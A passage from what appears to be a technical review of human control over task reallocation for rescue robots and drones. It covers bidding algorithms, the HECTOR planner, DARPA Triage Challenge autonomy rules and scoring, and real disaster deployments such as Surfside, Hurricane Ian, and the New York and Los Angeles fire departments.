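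The method also does not make the robots wait for approval. If the operator does nothing, the robots' own bids determine the allocation, so silence counts as consent, as it does under a veto. When the robots lose contact with the operator, the operator's last bid stays in force because the robots' bids have too low a priority to replace it. In the example, drone B would keep its bid of 11 for the delivery even if rotor damage had since reduced the drone's own estimate to 1. Guillet and colleagues mention conditional bids as a possible refinement but do not develop them. An expiry time on the operator's bids would be enough in many cases and would have the same effect as the limit that CERBERUS's stranded ANYmal lacked.

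### An operator who is always right

Guillet and colleagues tested I-CBBA only in simulation, with a program in place of the operator. Four robots worked through 50 tasks on a grid of 20 by 20 points. Each task sent a robot to a place where it might discover a second job, either making an observation or delivering supplies. Each robot could do only one of these two kinds of job. The robots bid according to distance, without information about the second jobs. The simulated operator had this information and placed high bids for robots that could do both the trip and the second job.

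The researchers ran 880 simulations, varying the share of tasks in which the operator intervened from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They measured delay by adding up the time from discovery to completion for every task.

When the operator intervened on every task, the delay for the second jobs fell by at least two-thirds in every scenario, and by as much as 85%. The robots took longer to reach new places because the nearest one no longer always went. Overall delay still fell by 24% to 30% in the scenarios where the work suited the team reasonably well.

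In the most lopsided scenario, where 39 of the 50 tasks led to one kind of job and only one led to the other, the robots had 17% less delay overall without the operator. With the operator bidding, the robots with the popular skill got nearly all the work, while the others stood idle when they could have gone ahead to explore. The delay in reaching new places increased by 460%. Each bid correctly matched a robot to a job it could do, but together the bids overloaded part of the team, much as DEFACTO's volunteers left some fire engines unused.

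These results are close to an upper limit on what the method can do, because the simulated operator knew what was at each location, never made a mistake and could bid on every task without getting tired. A person could hardly match this but wouldn't need to, since the share of trips on which the robot could also do the job it found rose linearly with the rate of intervention. Even occasional bids should therefore bring a proportionate benefit. More intervention also meant more messages between the robots, which is a drawback in a building with poor radio reception. The researchers left tests with failing communications for later.

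### HECTOR's four kinds of request

I-CBBA suits an operator who wants to adjust a single task. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is meant to let one operator direct dozens of robots, with the planner rearranging the fleet to fit the operator's requests. The operator can make four kinds of request.

| Request | What the operator provides | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| New mission | A description by voice, by text or from a template | Breaks it into tasks and adds them to the search for a plan |
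| Cancellation | An unfinished mission | Removes it and the plans that depended on it |
| New deadline or priority | The mission and its new values | Favours plans that advance the urgent missions |
| Reassignment | Certain robots and the mission they should join | Forms the teams again with those robots fixed in place |

HECTOR represents a mission as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and in what order. One template from the simulations is

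◇(delivery ∧ ◇survey) ∧ (¬capture U survey)

where ◇ means "eventually", ∧ "and", ¬ "not" and U "until". The robots have to make a delivery and then survey the area, and they may not start the capture task, in which they intercept moving targets, until the survey. The operator doesn't have to write this, since the software derives it from the description.

The planner then searches through ways of dividing the tasks among teams, and prefers plans with a low value of

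*χ* = max *T*ₖ + *η*₁ Σ *C*ₖ + *η*₂ Σ *w*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *T*ₖ is the time when team *k* finishes and *C*ₖ is the cost of its plan. For each mission *m*, *d*ₘ is the number of steps still missing and *w*ₘ is the priority the operator gave it. The constants *η*₁ and *η*₂ set the weight of cost and progress relative to finishing early. If the operator raises *w*ₘ, plans that leave mission *m* unfinished score worse.

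The planner decides how many robots of each kind a team needs before it chooses the individual robots. It represents each choice with a variable *b*ᵢₖ, which is 1 if robot *i* belongs to team *k* and 0 otherwise. A reassignment locks some of these variables. The operator can also forbid an assignment, which is not possible with bids. The planner sets the remaining variables so that the slowest team finishes as early as possible.

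One reassignment can therefore move robots that the operator never mentioned. Wang and colleagues allow for a limit on how many robots may change teams, which would reduce the kind of disruption that ORCHID's planner caused.

The planner commits to only a few tasks at a time (six in the main simulations). It makes a new plan when the teams have finished more than half of these, when the operator changes something, or when a team can't carry out its task. Work already under way continues. If a robot fails, the planner replaces it without anyone's approval.

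Wang and colleagues tell practitioners that the operator can "approve the formation of teams with assigned tasks". But approval isn't one of the four requests, and no step in the procedure makes a new plan wait for it. The planner sends the plan to the teams, and the operator's display changes at the same time.

### When two orders conflict

HECTOR waits for the operator to decide when the operator's requests contradict each other. In a simulation with 80 robots, the operator raised the priority of task 30 and also assigned ten robots of one type to task 27, which left too few of that type for task 30. The software displayed the conflict, and the operator chose to put task 30 first.

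In such a case the planner identifies the constraint that the requests violate and the missions or robots involved, and it makes no new plan until the operator revises the requests. Asking the operator is sensible here because only the operator knows which of the two orders matters more. RIAACT, DEFACTO's successor, could also dispute a commander's order, but it did so when it predicted that a different decision would produce a better result.

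The 80 robots finished 32 tasks in just over three minutes, during which HECTOR made 12 new plans. Computing a plan took 0.36 seconds on average and 0.87 at most. On a similar mission, a conventional method that planned for all robots and tasks at once needed 90 seconds on average, by which time the situation would have changed.

With planning this fast, the operator would become the slowest part of any approval step. If the operator had taken ten seconds to approve each of the 12 plans, some plan would have been awaiting approval for two of the three minutes. However, the simulated tasks were unusually short, at about half a minute each. In a building search where a robot spends ten minutes on a floor, new plans would be further apart, and ten-second checks would take up a much smaller share of the time.

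### Twelve drones on a relief mission

Wang and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation of disaster relief, with 12 drones and 10 tasks across three missions. The drones had to search for a workshop and a storage tank, deliver goods to fixed locations, and bring relief packages to workers who were moving.

The operator used all four kinds of request. One added a delivery of medical supplies to a new location, and another later extended its deadline because people had caused delays. The operator cancelled a routine supply delivery that was getting in the way of urgent rescue work. When workers asked for help in unexpected places, the operator took drone 7 off task 7 and sent it to help the team on task 6.

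This last change is clearly a task reallocation, and a person ordered it. That person heard about the need, chose drone 7 without a suggestion from the software, and told the planner, which rearranged the rest. Wang and colleagues don't describe how the drone's departure affected task 7.

The paper reports that the drones completed all the tasks. The average response time, which here means the time from a task's release to its completion, was 34.6 seconds. Replanning took 0.46 seconds on average.

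These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. They are identical to the paper's averages for a different simulation with 80 robots, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence. The paper also reports four replanning events in one sentence and ten in the next, and 50 subtasks in the text but 36 under the illustration. The claim that replanning took less than a second is more plausible, since it also held in the main simulation with 80 robots. With 170 robots, however, plans took up to 1.65 seconds.

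All published tests of HECTOR were run in simulation. Wang and colleagues did not measure the operator's workload or report how long the operator took to resolve the conflict between tasks 27 and 30. When they gave each robot a 5% or 10% chance of failing, fleets of up to 170 robots still completed every task, but needed more robots and usually more time.

Communication is a bigger obstacle. Robots in a team coordinate by exchanging messages, which they can't do if the network splits. In one test, delaying messages by 10 to 100 milliseconds raised the time for a capture task from 31 to 41 seconds. Robots in the Subterranean Challenge could be out of contact for many minutes. Wang and colleagues are still working on intermittent links. For a search inside a building, they would also have to decide what a drone should do when the operator has reassigned it but the order hasn't arrived.

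## Competitions that restrict human intervention, 2023–2026

HECTOR's operator could change the plan during the mission, but the organizers of the DARPA Triage Challenge restricted what people could decide. Robots in this contest search a mock disaster site for casualties and help medics decide whom to treat first (triage). By the final in November 2026, teams could not confirm or reject their software's judgement of a casualty, and a clock ran whenever a team member went to the controls. The only evidence about these rules comes from the competition, where actors and manikins played the casualties.

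### Three events

DARPA launched its Triage Challenge in November 2023 and held one event each autumn, the first two in Georgia and the final at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. *DARPA Triage Challenge* (Pamplin, 2026), a summary by the program's manager, compares the three events.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Not required | Preferred | Required |
| Robots per team | 5 | 5 | 10 |
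| Casualties per course | 9–18 | 18–30 | Up to 50 |
| Conditions | Daylight, casualties lying still and far apart | Darkness, smoke, some casualties walking | A building with several floors, a large rubble pile, medics on the course |

DARPA's own accounts differ on whether teams had to operate with full autonomy in 2025. Pamplin lists autonomy as preferred, but DARPA's *Systems Competition* states that it was required, as DARPA's *Challenge Event 1* had announced beforehand. Medics also worked with the robots for the first time that year, in a special event alongside the scored runs, according to DARPA (2025).

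The final began with four courses called gates, each testing one skill: finding casualties, sorting them quickly, assessing their injuries in detail, and measuring heart and breathing rates from a distance. The best four teams could then go on to runs with medics, and the best two of those to a single championship run. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), in the final version of 24 August, required autonomous operation during at least 60% of each run on the first three gates. This was looser than DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* suggests when it describes the qualifiers as teams that pass the gates "at full autonomy".

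### Judgements that only software may make

DARPA divides autonomy into triage and navigation. On every course, software alone must find people, decide who is a casualty, assess each casualty's condition and assign each a category. Team members may not mark a region of interest, take a photograph, mark a casualty on an image, or confirm or reject a category or injury that the software proposes.

In the Subterranean Challenge, each team's single supervisor did much of this work. The Triage Challenge prohibits this and also bars team members from speaking to casualties through a robot, so the software has to ask the questions and interpret the answers.

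The organizers also tried to prevent less obvious kinds of human help. At the gates and in the championship run, the supervisor worked in a tent away from the launch area and talked with the people there over radios that DARPA could monitor. They could discuss safety, batteries and faults, but the team lost the run if anyone described the course or the casualties over the radio.

The restrictions on navigation are looser. A person may take control of a robot, but the time counts against the team. The boundary between triage and navigation is sometimes unclear. For example, a supervisor who sees a hand sticking out of the rubble in a robot's video is not allowed to mark it on the image, but could apparently drive the robot towards it and let the software find the casualty.

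### A clock on the controls

DARPA defines teleoperation much more broadly than direct driving, as "any human intervention with the controllers, keyboards, mouse, etc."

The officials time how long anyone spends in a marked zone, which extends four feet (1.2 metres) around the supervisor's tables, so they don't need to establish what a person did at the keyboard. Pilots put their controllers on another table by the launch area, and touching that table or anything on it counts as entering the zone. The officials record at least one second for each entry and count the rest of the run as autonomous.

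The 60% threshold leaves 12 minutes for human input in a 30-minute run, six minutes in the 15-minute first gate, and two minutes in the five-minute second gate.

The rules have no specific provision for robots that propose new tasks, so the rules' effect on approval has to be inferred. To approve a proposal, the supervisor has to go to the base station and press a key. This counts as teleoperation under DARPA's definition, and it uses as much of the allowance as driving a robot for the same length of time.

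The rules might even forbid approval. Under another clause, the supervisor may use the base station only to teleoperate once a robot is on the course. If officials took "teleoperate" to mean driving the robot, they would have to disallow a click that approves a new task. They might also object to the supervisor approving a visit to a suspected casualty, because this could amount to confirming what the software had found.

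If officials do allow such clicks and time them, the four ways of authorizing a change use the allowance very differently.

| Arrangement | When the clock runs |
|---|---|
| Order | For every change, while the supervisor enters the command |
| Approval | For every proposal, including those that anybody would accept |
| Veto | Only when the supervisor stops a change |
| Report later | Only when the supervisor overrides a change |

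A team that wants to conserve its intervention allowance will therefore prefer a veto to approval, and may use neither. But approving a task change can take much less time than the driving it replaces, as it probably would have for MARBLE's robot at the narrow cave passage.

Short approvals still add up with a large team. If each of ten robots proposed a new task six times in 30 minutes, the supervisor would have to answer 60 proposals, which at 12 seconds each would take the whole 12 minutes. The supervisor could save time by reading the proposals from outside the zone, since DARPA allows extra screens as long as they have no controls within reach. The clock would then run only while the supervisor stepped in and pressed the key.

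Time in the zone is easy to measure, but it only roughly indicates how much a team depends on people. A minute of driving one robot counts against the whole team, even if the other nine robots are working by themselves. A supervisor who sat at a screen throughout a run without touching anything would score no autonomy. MARBLE's supervisor in the Subterranean final would have been within the limit if only driving counted, but far over it if he was at his screen for the whole hour.

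### What the bonus is worth

In the medic runs, a team that reached 60% autonomy earned 15 extra points. The ordinary score, out of 100, was

100 × (0.2 × *L*/*N* + 0.25*S*₁ + 0.25*S*₂ + 0.15*E* + 0.15*B*)

*N* is the number of casualties who would die during the run without treatment, and *L* is how many of them medics reach in time. *S*₁ measures how early the robots find casualties, and *S*₂ measures how early they classify them correctly. *E* is the accuracy of the evacuation priorities. *B* is the share of seats on the first evacuation vehicles that go to the most urgent cases.

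The two measures of speed use the same formula. For finding casualties it is

*S*₁ = max{0, Σ (from *i* = 1 to *T*) of (*F*ᵢ − 0.5*K*ᵢ) / (*CT*)}

where *C* is the number of casualties, *F*ᵢ is how many of them the robots have found by the *i*-th five-second interval, and *K*ᵢ is how many false reports they have sent by then. The measure covers 25 minutes, so *T* is 300. For *S*₂ it covers 15 minutes, so *T* is 180.

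If the robots find every casualty one minute sooner, each casualty counts for 12 more intervals, *S*₁ rises by 12/300, and the score rises by one point. Classifying every casualty one minute sooner adds 25 × 12/180, or about 1.7 points. The 15-point bonus is therefore worth as much as finding and classifying every casualty more than five and a half minutes sooner, or as treating three-quarters of the casualties who would otherwise die.

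This creates a bad incentive near the threshold. In a hypothetical case, eight casualties will die without treatment, two of them are in a cellar, and a robot is stuck outside the door. The supervisor has already used 12 minutes of a 30-minute run. Driving the robot inside would let the medics save both people, which adds five points for treatment and probably a few more for finding and evacuating them. But the team would lose 15 points, so it would score higher by leaving the robot where it is.

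Below the threshold, human input carries no direct penalty. A team that expects to need only five minutes at the controls can use another five for approvals and keep its bonus. The rules most discourage approvals in teams that already have to drive their robots a lot, which are probably the teams whose software most needs checking.

### Emergency stops and lost links

DARPA left safety decisions to people. A team's safety officer can stop a robot by radio, and a ground robot must then halt within 30 seconds and stay where it is. Only the supervisor may authorize and carry out a reset. DARPA staff have a separate switch that pauses all the ground robots. If a robot comes too close to a casualty, a course official decides whether the run can continue. A collision with a casualty ends the run.

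Stopping a robot is therefore quick and needs nobody's agreement, but restarting it requires approval. This makes sense because a premature restart could injure someone, while an unnecessary stop wastes only a little time. The supervisor may also know something the safety officer doesn't, such as where the team's other robots are. The reset probably uses up some of the team's allowance, since the supervisor has to go to the controls to do it.

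A drone that loses its radio link usually flies back to where it took off. Inside a building it would probably hit something on the way, so DARPA tells teams to make small drones land where they are if they lose the link indoors. A drone that has landed on the course may not take off again during that run.

As with the return rules in the Subterranean Challenge, no operator approves this change of task at the time, but here the drone stops its work entirely. A drone that lands in a storeroom stays there even if the link returns a second later. It still counts towards the limit of ten active robots, so a team at the limit can't send a spare to finish the search.

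Teams therefore have to choose carefully how long a drone waits before treating the link as lost. If the wait is too short, a brief dropout behind a concrete wall ends the drone's run. If it is too long, the drone keeps flying near casualties while nobody can stop it by radio.

### Updates from medics

Medics entered the course ten minutes into a run, when the casualties' simulated conditions began to change. Each team gave the medics a map on a phone showing where the casualties were, which were urgent, and which had severe bleeding or trouble breathing. The medics had at least an hour beforehand to learn to use the map.

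DARPA considers the medics and their phones part of the team's system, and lets teams build software that takes in the medics' updates. A medic who records that a casualty has been treated could cause a robot to skip that person and examine someone else, without anyone touching the base station. Because the medic's phone is outside the marked zones, the update apparently wouldn't start the clock. A medic could presumably also correct a casualty's category, since the ban on confirming or rejecting categories applies to the competing team.

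The final's rules leave rescuers more room than the robots' builders to influence the robots. This is more like the World Trade Center response, where rescuers chose the robots' tasks, than the Subterranean Challenge. It also gives the decision to someone who can see the patient. But a medic trying to stop severe bleeding can't answer proposals from ten robots, so such a system would have to get the information it needs from the notes medics already make. Teams did not have to use the updates, and some may have given the medics only a map.

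### Arguments for and against the rules

The main argument for limiting human input is the shortage of responders at mass-casualty incidents. "We simply do not have enough responders," Elenberg, of Carnegie Mellon's Team Chiron, said in an interview quoted in eWeek's *Inside DARPA’s High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots*. A system that needs several trained people to check its findings occupies some of the staff it is meant to free up.

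Checking would also be slow. CSIRO's operators averaged 31 seconds per detection in Brisbane when they weren't directing robots. At that rate, checking 50 casualties would take almost 26 minutes, in a contest where some of the injured needed treatment within five. Operators under pressure might be quicker, but they would also have to check false reports.

The ban also makes the results easier to interpret. If a supervisor could correct the software during a run, a high score might reflect a good supervisor and poor software, and the organizers would need detailed records to tell the difference. With the marked zone, they can check compliance simply by watching where people stand.

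The argument for human intervention is that people notice things that software misses. Josh Gaus, who works on RoboScout's drones, told the University of Maryland that some casualties will be half buried, hidden by leaves or missing a limb. He said people are good at recognizing such cases, but robots will miss them if their training data did not include any. In his view, the key is to work out which tasks suit robots and which suit people. The rules already decide much of this by assigning the whole first assessment to the software.

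Medics provide a later check because they examine the casualties they reach. This check gives less protection to a person the software has wrongly classed as non-urgent than to one it has wrongly classed as urgent, because the first may wait a long time for a medic. It doesn't help a casualty the robots never found unless a medic happens to pass by.

The biggest drawback for operator approval is that the rules reward teams for building robots that change tasks without it. A team has little reason to design a clear approval screen if using it takes time from the same allowance as driving. The contest is therefore a good test of what triage software can do in the first minutes of a disaster, but a poor model for deciding how much human control a real response should have. DARPA could have set separate time allowances for driving and for yes-or-no answers. That would still have rewarded independent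 robots, and it would have shown whether a few seconds of approval could replace minutes of driving.

### RoboScout's win

The University of Maryland's RoboScout won the final and its grand prize of $1.5 million, according to DARPA. DART, a team from the research organization Battelle, finished second and received $500,000.

Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that the simulated disaster was a tornado that struck an outdoor market and left 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others were wandering around asking for help. RoboScout used three Spot robots and built its own drones.

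Maryland Today's *Robots to the Rescue* describes how the team imagines a real response. Medical staff would set up the drones, the Spot robots and a base station that runs the AI models, and an operator would launch the drones to make a first survey. A person would still decide when and where the search begins, even if software chose most of the tasks after that.

DART had been the stronger team until then. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* ranks DART first in both earlier years, with 728 points to RoboScout's 630 in 2025, though RoboScout had already beaten DART on that year's night course, 247 to 192. At the final, DART won three of the four gate prizes, for finding casualties, rapid triage and assessing injuries. RoboScout won the fourth, for vital signs, and beat DART when medics took part.

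One possible explanation is that finding and classifying casualties well is not enough, and that RoboScout's system was more useful to the medics. But the gate prizes depended on the average of two runs and the grand prize on a single run, so bad luck, such as one lost drone or one slow medic, could have decided the result.

The result also can't show whether the winner relied less on people. Both teams must have reached 60% autonomy on the first three gates, because this was required to enter the medic runs. DARPA's list of winners doesn't give the teams' scores in the final, the time they spent at the controls or the number of links they lost. The bonus would have been the same whether a team used all of its 12 minutes or none of them.

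## Robots at real disasters since 2017

Fire and rescue services have sent robots to many more emergencies since Amatrice, and most of those robots were drones. People still chose the tasks, as they had at the World Trade Center and Fukushima. The evidence in this section comes from real emergencies, apart from one government field test in Texas. Researchers who took part in the hurricane responses have described them in detail, but most of the fire-department cases come from short news and trade reports.

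### Two kinds of flying at Surfside

A condominium in Surfside, Florida, collapsed in the early hours of 24 June 2021, killing 98 people (Werner 2022, *Fire Technology*). Miami-Dade Fire Rescue flew a drone with a thermal camera over the rubble in the dark to survey the site and look for survivors. Over the following days, responders used at least nine drone models and flew 304 missions for strategic operations alone, according to DroneXL (2021).

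Murphy explains in the Texas A&M account that the fire department's own pilots did the tactical flying, around the clock and whenever responders asked for it. The Florida State University team brought extra drones and mapping expertise. In Marketplace's *What technology can and can't do to aid first responders in Surfside*, Murphy said the team took the memory cards out of the drones, made maps, annotated images and sent them over the internet to a server for incident command. Commanders could therefore plan from the latest map, and responders who needed an answer at once could ask a fire department pilot to look.

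Both teams also flew drones indoors, avoiding rubble, to search for pets. They found none, so responders went up in a lift and left an animal trap on a balcony, which also failed. Using the trap meant moving the task from drones to people, which would not have been an option for a program that could only choose among drones.

### Changing priorities after Hurricane Ian

Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022 and spread the work over a far larger area. FL-UAS1, a state task force led by Florida State University, made 281 drone flights for 44 missions in a week. *Quantitative Data Analysis* (Manzini, Murphy and Merrick, 2023) describes this as the most flights documented at any disaster up to then. Incident command requested the missions. According to *Wireless Network Demands of Data Products from Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Manzini, Murphy and colleagues, 2023), the crews met near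 dawn at a forward base, received their tasks and travelled to one or more places.

| Date | Main work | Missions | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Inspecting bridges and other infrastructure | 6 | 15 |
| 30 September | The same, plus a first mapping mission and inland flooding | 5 | 27 |
| 1 October | Damage surveys combined with quick mapping | 14 | 121 |
| 2 October | Almost entirely mapping | 9 | 52 |
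| 3 October | Finding stranded boats, then searching them | 8 | 17 |
| 4 October | Searching inside buildings | 1 | 20 |
| 5 October | Searching inside buildings, cars and boats | 1 | 27 |

The daily figures add up to 279 flights, two short of the paper's total.

Pilots mostly flew the drones by hand during the first inspections, switched to pre-programmed routes for mapping, and returned to manual flying for the indoor searches. People chose every task, even when some of the flying was automated. The indoor searches began because urban search and rescue commanders found upper floors and interiors slow and difficult to search on foot and asked for drones.

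The storm had set boats adrift or pushed them into the mangroves around San Carlos Island, and there might have been victims on board. On 3 October, crews first photographed the boats from directly above, and the team combined the pictures into a map. Later that day the crews got a new task, to fly low and search the boats that were hard to reach. Manzini and colleagues don't name the person who ordered the change.

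Bidding like CSIRO's could have helped to decide which crew should go to which boat, since travel time mattered a lot. It would have been much less useful for deciding whether to stop mapping and start searching, because that depended on how likely people were to be on the boats and what else the search needed that day.

If software had proposed the assignments at dawn, a supervisor could have checked and approved them in a few minutes while the crews were still at the base. A change at midday would have had to reach crews who were often 12 miles away.

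The crews were not free to choose their own tasks. On 1 October one crew surveyed the Fort Myers pier with no assigned objective, which Manzini and colleagues list as an unauthorized flight and a human failure. Another crew had orders to assess damaged infrastructure but also tried to map the area. It didn't know the mapping procedure, and its video was useless for making a map. Manzini and colleagues recommend more training for the common types of mission. They also recommend reminding pilots not to make flights that don't serve their assigned mission, because such flights add risk and delay the data. Emergency managers who object to a pilot's unassigned flight would probably also object to one that a drone started on its own.

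### Pictures that travelled by car

In the first four days, the task force flew 34 missions and collected 636 gigabytes of pictures and video. It had brought six kinds of wireless connection, including satellite terminals and mobile phones, but even together they could not handle that much data. Team members drove 40 minutes to a university, but its wireless network was also too slow. Data managers then made nightly trips to the Collier County emergency operations center, the nearest one with an intact wired connection.

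Half of the data came from within about 12 miles of the base, though some missions were as far as 70 miles away. A typical mission produced about 8.5 gigabytes. Manzini and colleagues calculated that a wireless network would need to carry about 8 gigabytes an hour, and ideally 60, to be reliably faster than transporting the data by car.

During the response to Hurricane Ian, as in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a weak signal could have carried an approval, but the pictures needed to judge a proposal were delayed. Operators in the contest waited up to 30 seconds for a new view, while at Hurricane Ian the wait could last until the evening.

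The network study recommends that drone control not depend on the internet during a disaster. It also recommends processing data on or near the drone and expecting that someone may have to carry the data by hand. A task-allocation system that ran on a distant server might have worked well in an exercise but failed in the first three days after the storm, when the information was most valuable.

### Software that labelled damage a day late

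Manzini, Perali and colleagues used software to assess building damage after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, as they describe in *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025). The software took a map made from drone photographs and labelled each building by how badly the storm had damaged it. Their review of earlier work suggests that this was the first such system for drone pictures that emergency managers used in a real response.

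Agencies with authority over the area directed the drones to meet their own objectives, and the software had no part in choosing the flights. The researchers used whatever suitable pictures came back. These took about a day to reach them, mainly because connections were poor and other work had priority on the network. If the software had proposed new flights, it would have based them on pictures about a day old.

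A slow link also made the labels worse. After Helene, the field team shrank the pictures of Dekle Beach so that they would reach decision-makers sooner. The researchers considered the resulting labels invalid and didn't pass them on. When they later ran the software on the full-size pictures, the label changed for 82.6% of the buildings, apparently 38 out of 46. A slow link could therefore degrade a proposal before the operator sees it, whereas most discussions of approval over a weak link concern whether the operator's answer will arrive.

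The people receiving the results were also overloaded. During Debby, the one mapping specialist available to the drone operation at an emergency operations center soon had too much to do. Other staff had trouble with the specialized map files, so the researchers added ordinary documents with street addresses. A commander might well find it easier to approve a request to "send a drone to 14 Beach Road" than one that shows the location as a coloured shape on a map.

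### Sending a robot to a fire

The Fire Department of New York has a specialized robotics team with four roles, which McNabb (2026) describes in *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations*:

- An officer leads the team, interprets the data and reports to the incident commander.
- An operator controls the drone or robot.
- An assistant supports the operator and watches over safety.
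- A data specialist manages the video feeds, processing and storage.

McNabb doesn't say who may redirect a robot once it is working. Given these roles, a commander's request would probably go through the officer, who would know what the robot was doing and could tell the operator directly. The team is larger than the pair that ran each robot at the World Trade Center, partly because it also has to make the data usable for a commander.

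The department sent drones and a four-legged Spot robot to a leak in a 24-inch steam main near Grand Central. The robot got close enough to the heat to record thermal and environmental data. The data helped responders find the source, and repair crews could then order the right parts. As in the 2001 boiler-room search, the robot's information changed what people did next.

New York's fire department has two Spot robots, one with sensors and one with an arm. It sent one into a collapsed parking garage. Captain Michael Leo says in *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations* that the department didn't want to send in people or dogs because of a secondary collapse. The crew steered the robot along ramps and open spaces to avoid most of the rubble, which Leo said is usually difficult for robots.

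ABC7 New York's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* reported in February 2026 that the FDNY's robots had been to only one emergency, the 2023 garage collapse. McNabb reported the steam leak about a month later, so the leak may have happened after ABC7's report, or ABC7 may have missed it. Either way, the department has had little practice changing a ground robot's task during a real incident.

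Drones go out more often, and New York at one stage had a standing rule for when to send them. ASIS International (2018) reports that the city sent them to fires of second alarm or greater, meaning the more serious ones, and streamed the video to the incident commander. They had flown at 26 fires by December 2017. The rule settled in advance whether to send a drone, but the people at the fire decided how to use it.

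In Los Angeles, the incident commander decides whether to use the Thermite RS3, a tracked robot that sprays water and pushes debris with a plough (Los Angeles City Council, *Public Safety Committee Report*, 2020). The robot is stationed with firefighters certified in urban search and rescue, and a person drives it by remote control using video from the robot (LAFD, 2020). The council report does not give the size of the crew.

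The robot's first job came from a change of task. It was on its way to its official debut on 13 October 2020 when the department diverted it to a fire in several industrial buildings, as Route Fifty (2020) reports. Three hours later, firefighters received an order to leave the buildings because the risk to them had become too great, and the robot went in to fight the fire from inside.

Petrillo reports that the department used the robot at 39 fires in about three years. In January 2026, the department sent a robot into a culvert where debris was burning beneath a wooden parking structure, 154 feet (47 metres) from the entrance, according to Firehouse's *Robot Helps LAFD Extinguish Debris Fire in Tunnel* (2026).

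A smaller fire department may have to find a robot after the fire has started. In September 2025, crews had to withdraw from a burning aluminium plant in Oswego County, New York, and wanted to know where the fire was hottest so that they could aim water from above. Around midnight, an official phoned the county's robotics coordinator and asked, "Is Spot available?" This account comes from Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot and has an interest in a flattering story, but the phone call is a believable example of how a commander gets a robot.

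The two big departments offer practical lessons for others. Richard Diede of Los Angeles thinks the robot's greatest value is keeping crews out of places they might not survive, according to Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026). Leo wants stronger communications, better ways to combine data from different robots, AI to help analyse that data, and open systems that let equipment from several makers work together. McNabb's summary of Leo's talk doesn't include software for assigning robots among these needs. Leo also warned that many robots are still hard to operate in demanding conditions.

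### Operators in Kyiv and El Paso

Rescuers in Ukraine often work under the threat of a second strike on the same place, which gives them a strong reason to operate machines from a distance. Inna Kovtun, who leads the robotics and drone team of Kyiv's State Emergency Service, trained as an operator in Austria and Germany. In UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike*, she called robots "a support tool" and said they were excellent in skilled hands but would never replace people. Her description fits direct control by trained operators, but it doesn't show who can order an operator to change task.

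The US Department of Homeland Security brought first responders to El Paso, Texas, to assess a four-legged robot and a set of mobile radios, as Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) reported in October. The robot is a version of Spot called Cerberus, unrelated to the team of the same name that won the Subterranean Challenge. Responders move it by remote control and look through its cameras. The radios form a mobile ad hoc network and can relay messages for one another, so a signal can reach deep into a building.

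Such a network could help with task changes by keeping an operator in contact with a robot for longer and by letting two robots inside exchange messages even if neither could reach the entrance directly. The department's announcement includes no test results, such as how far the signal reached or how often it failed.

### How much has carried over from competitions

Some of the equipment used in these emergencies is the same as in DARPA's contests. CSIRO, MARBLE and RoboScout all used Spots in the contests, and the El Paso radios do much the same job as the relays that robots dropped underground. But none of the accounts of these emergencies mentions choosing tasks through bidding between robots, priority regions or time budgets for a robot out of contact, and none describes software moving a robot or drone from one task to another during a live emergency. News reports often leave out how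 the software works, so such a case may exist.

One reason is that several of these emergencies involved a single ground robot, and an auction needs at least two bidders. New York has two robots, but they carry different equipment and work as a pair, so neither could easily take over the other's job. Hurricane Ian is a much better case for allocation software because up to ten organizations flew drones in one day, but commanders there were assigning human crews who brought drones with them.

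### Who else has to agree

The chain of command would limit such software even if it worked well. In Los Angeles the incident commander decides whether to use the robot, and in Florida incident command requested the missions. An operator who approved a robot's proposal to leave its assigned area could exceed their own authority, as the crew at the Fort Myers pier did.

There is less evidence on legal liability. Liability influenced how Kruijff and colleagues assigned authority at Mirandola, but that doesn't show what a court would decide if a robot left a victim because its software ranked another task higher.

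Aviation rules also involve people outside the response. The FAA's *Drone Debrief* says that licensed pilots fly public safety agencies' drones, and that agencies can get waivers to fly them out of sight and emergency authorizations at any hour. The waivers now take days instead of more than a year, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drones as First Responder Go Aloft in NYC*. New York's police control their pre-positioned drones from headquarters, while officers on the ground can watch the video. A pilot at headquarters still controls the drone but can't directly see other aircraft near it.

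After Hurricane Ian, drone crews often had to pause because crewed aircraft were flying nearby. A temporary flight restriction helped only partly, and Manzini and colleagues recommend that drone teams coordinate with crewed aviation early. The requirements are stricter near Washington, D.C. Jason Cokinos, who commands the air support unit in Montgomery County, Maryland, told a University of Virginia discussion that "every mission requires approval: altitude, radius, everything". If software there proposed sending a drone beyond the agreed radius, the operator's approval would not be enough, and a 30-second veto window would probably be too short even to reach airspace controllers.
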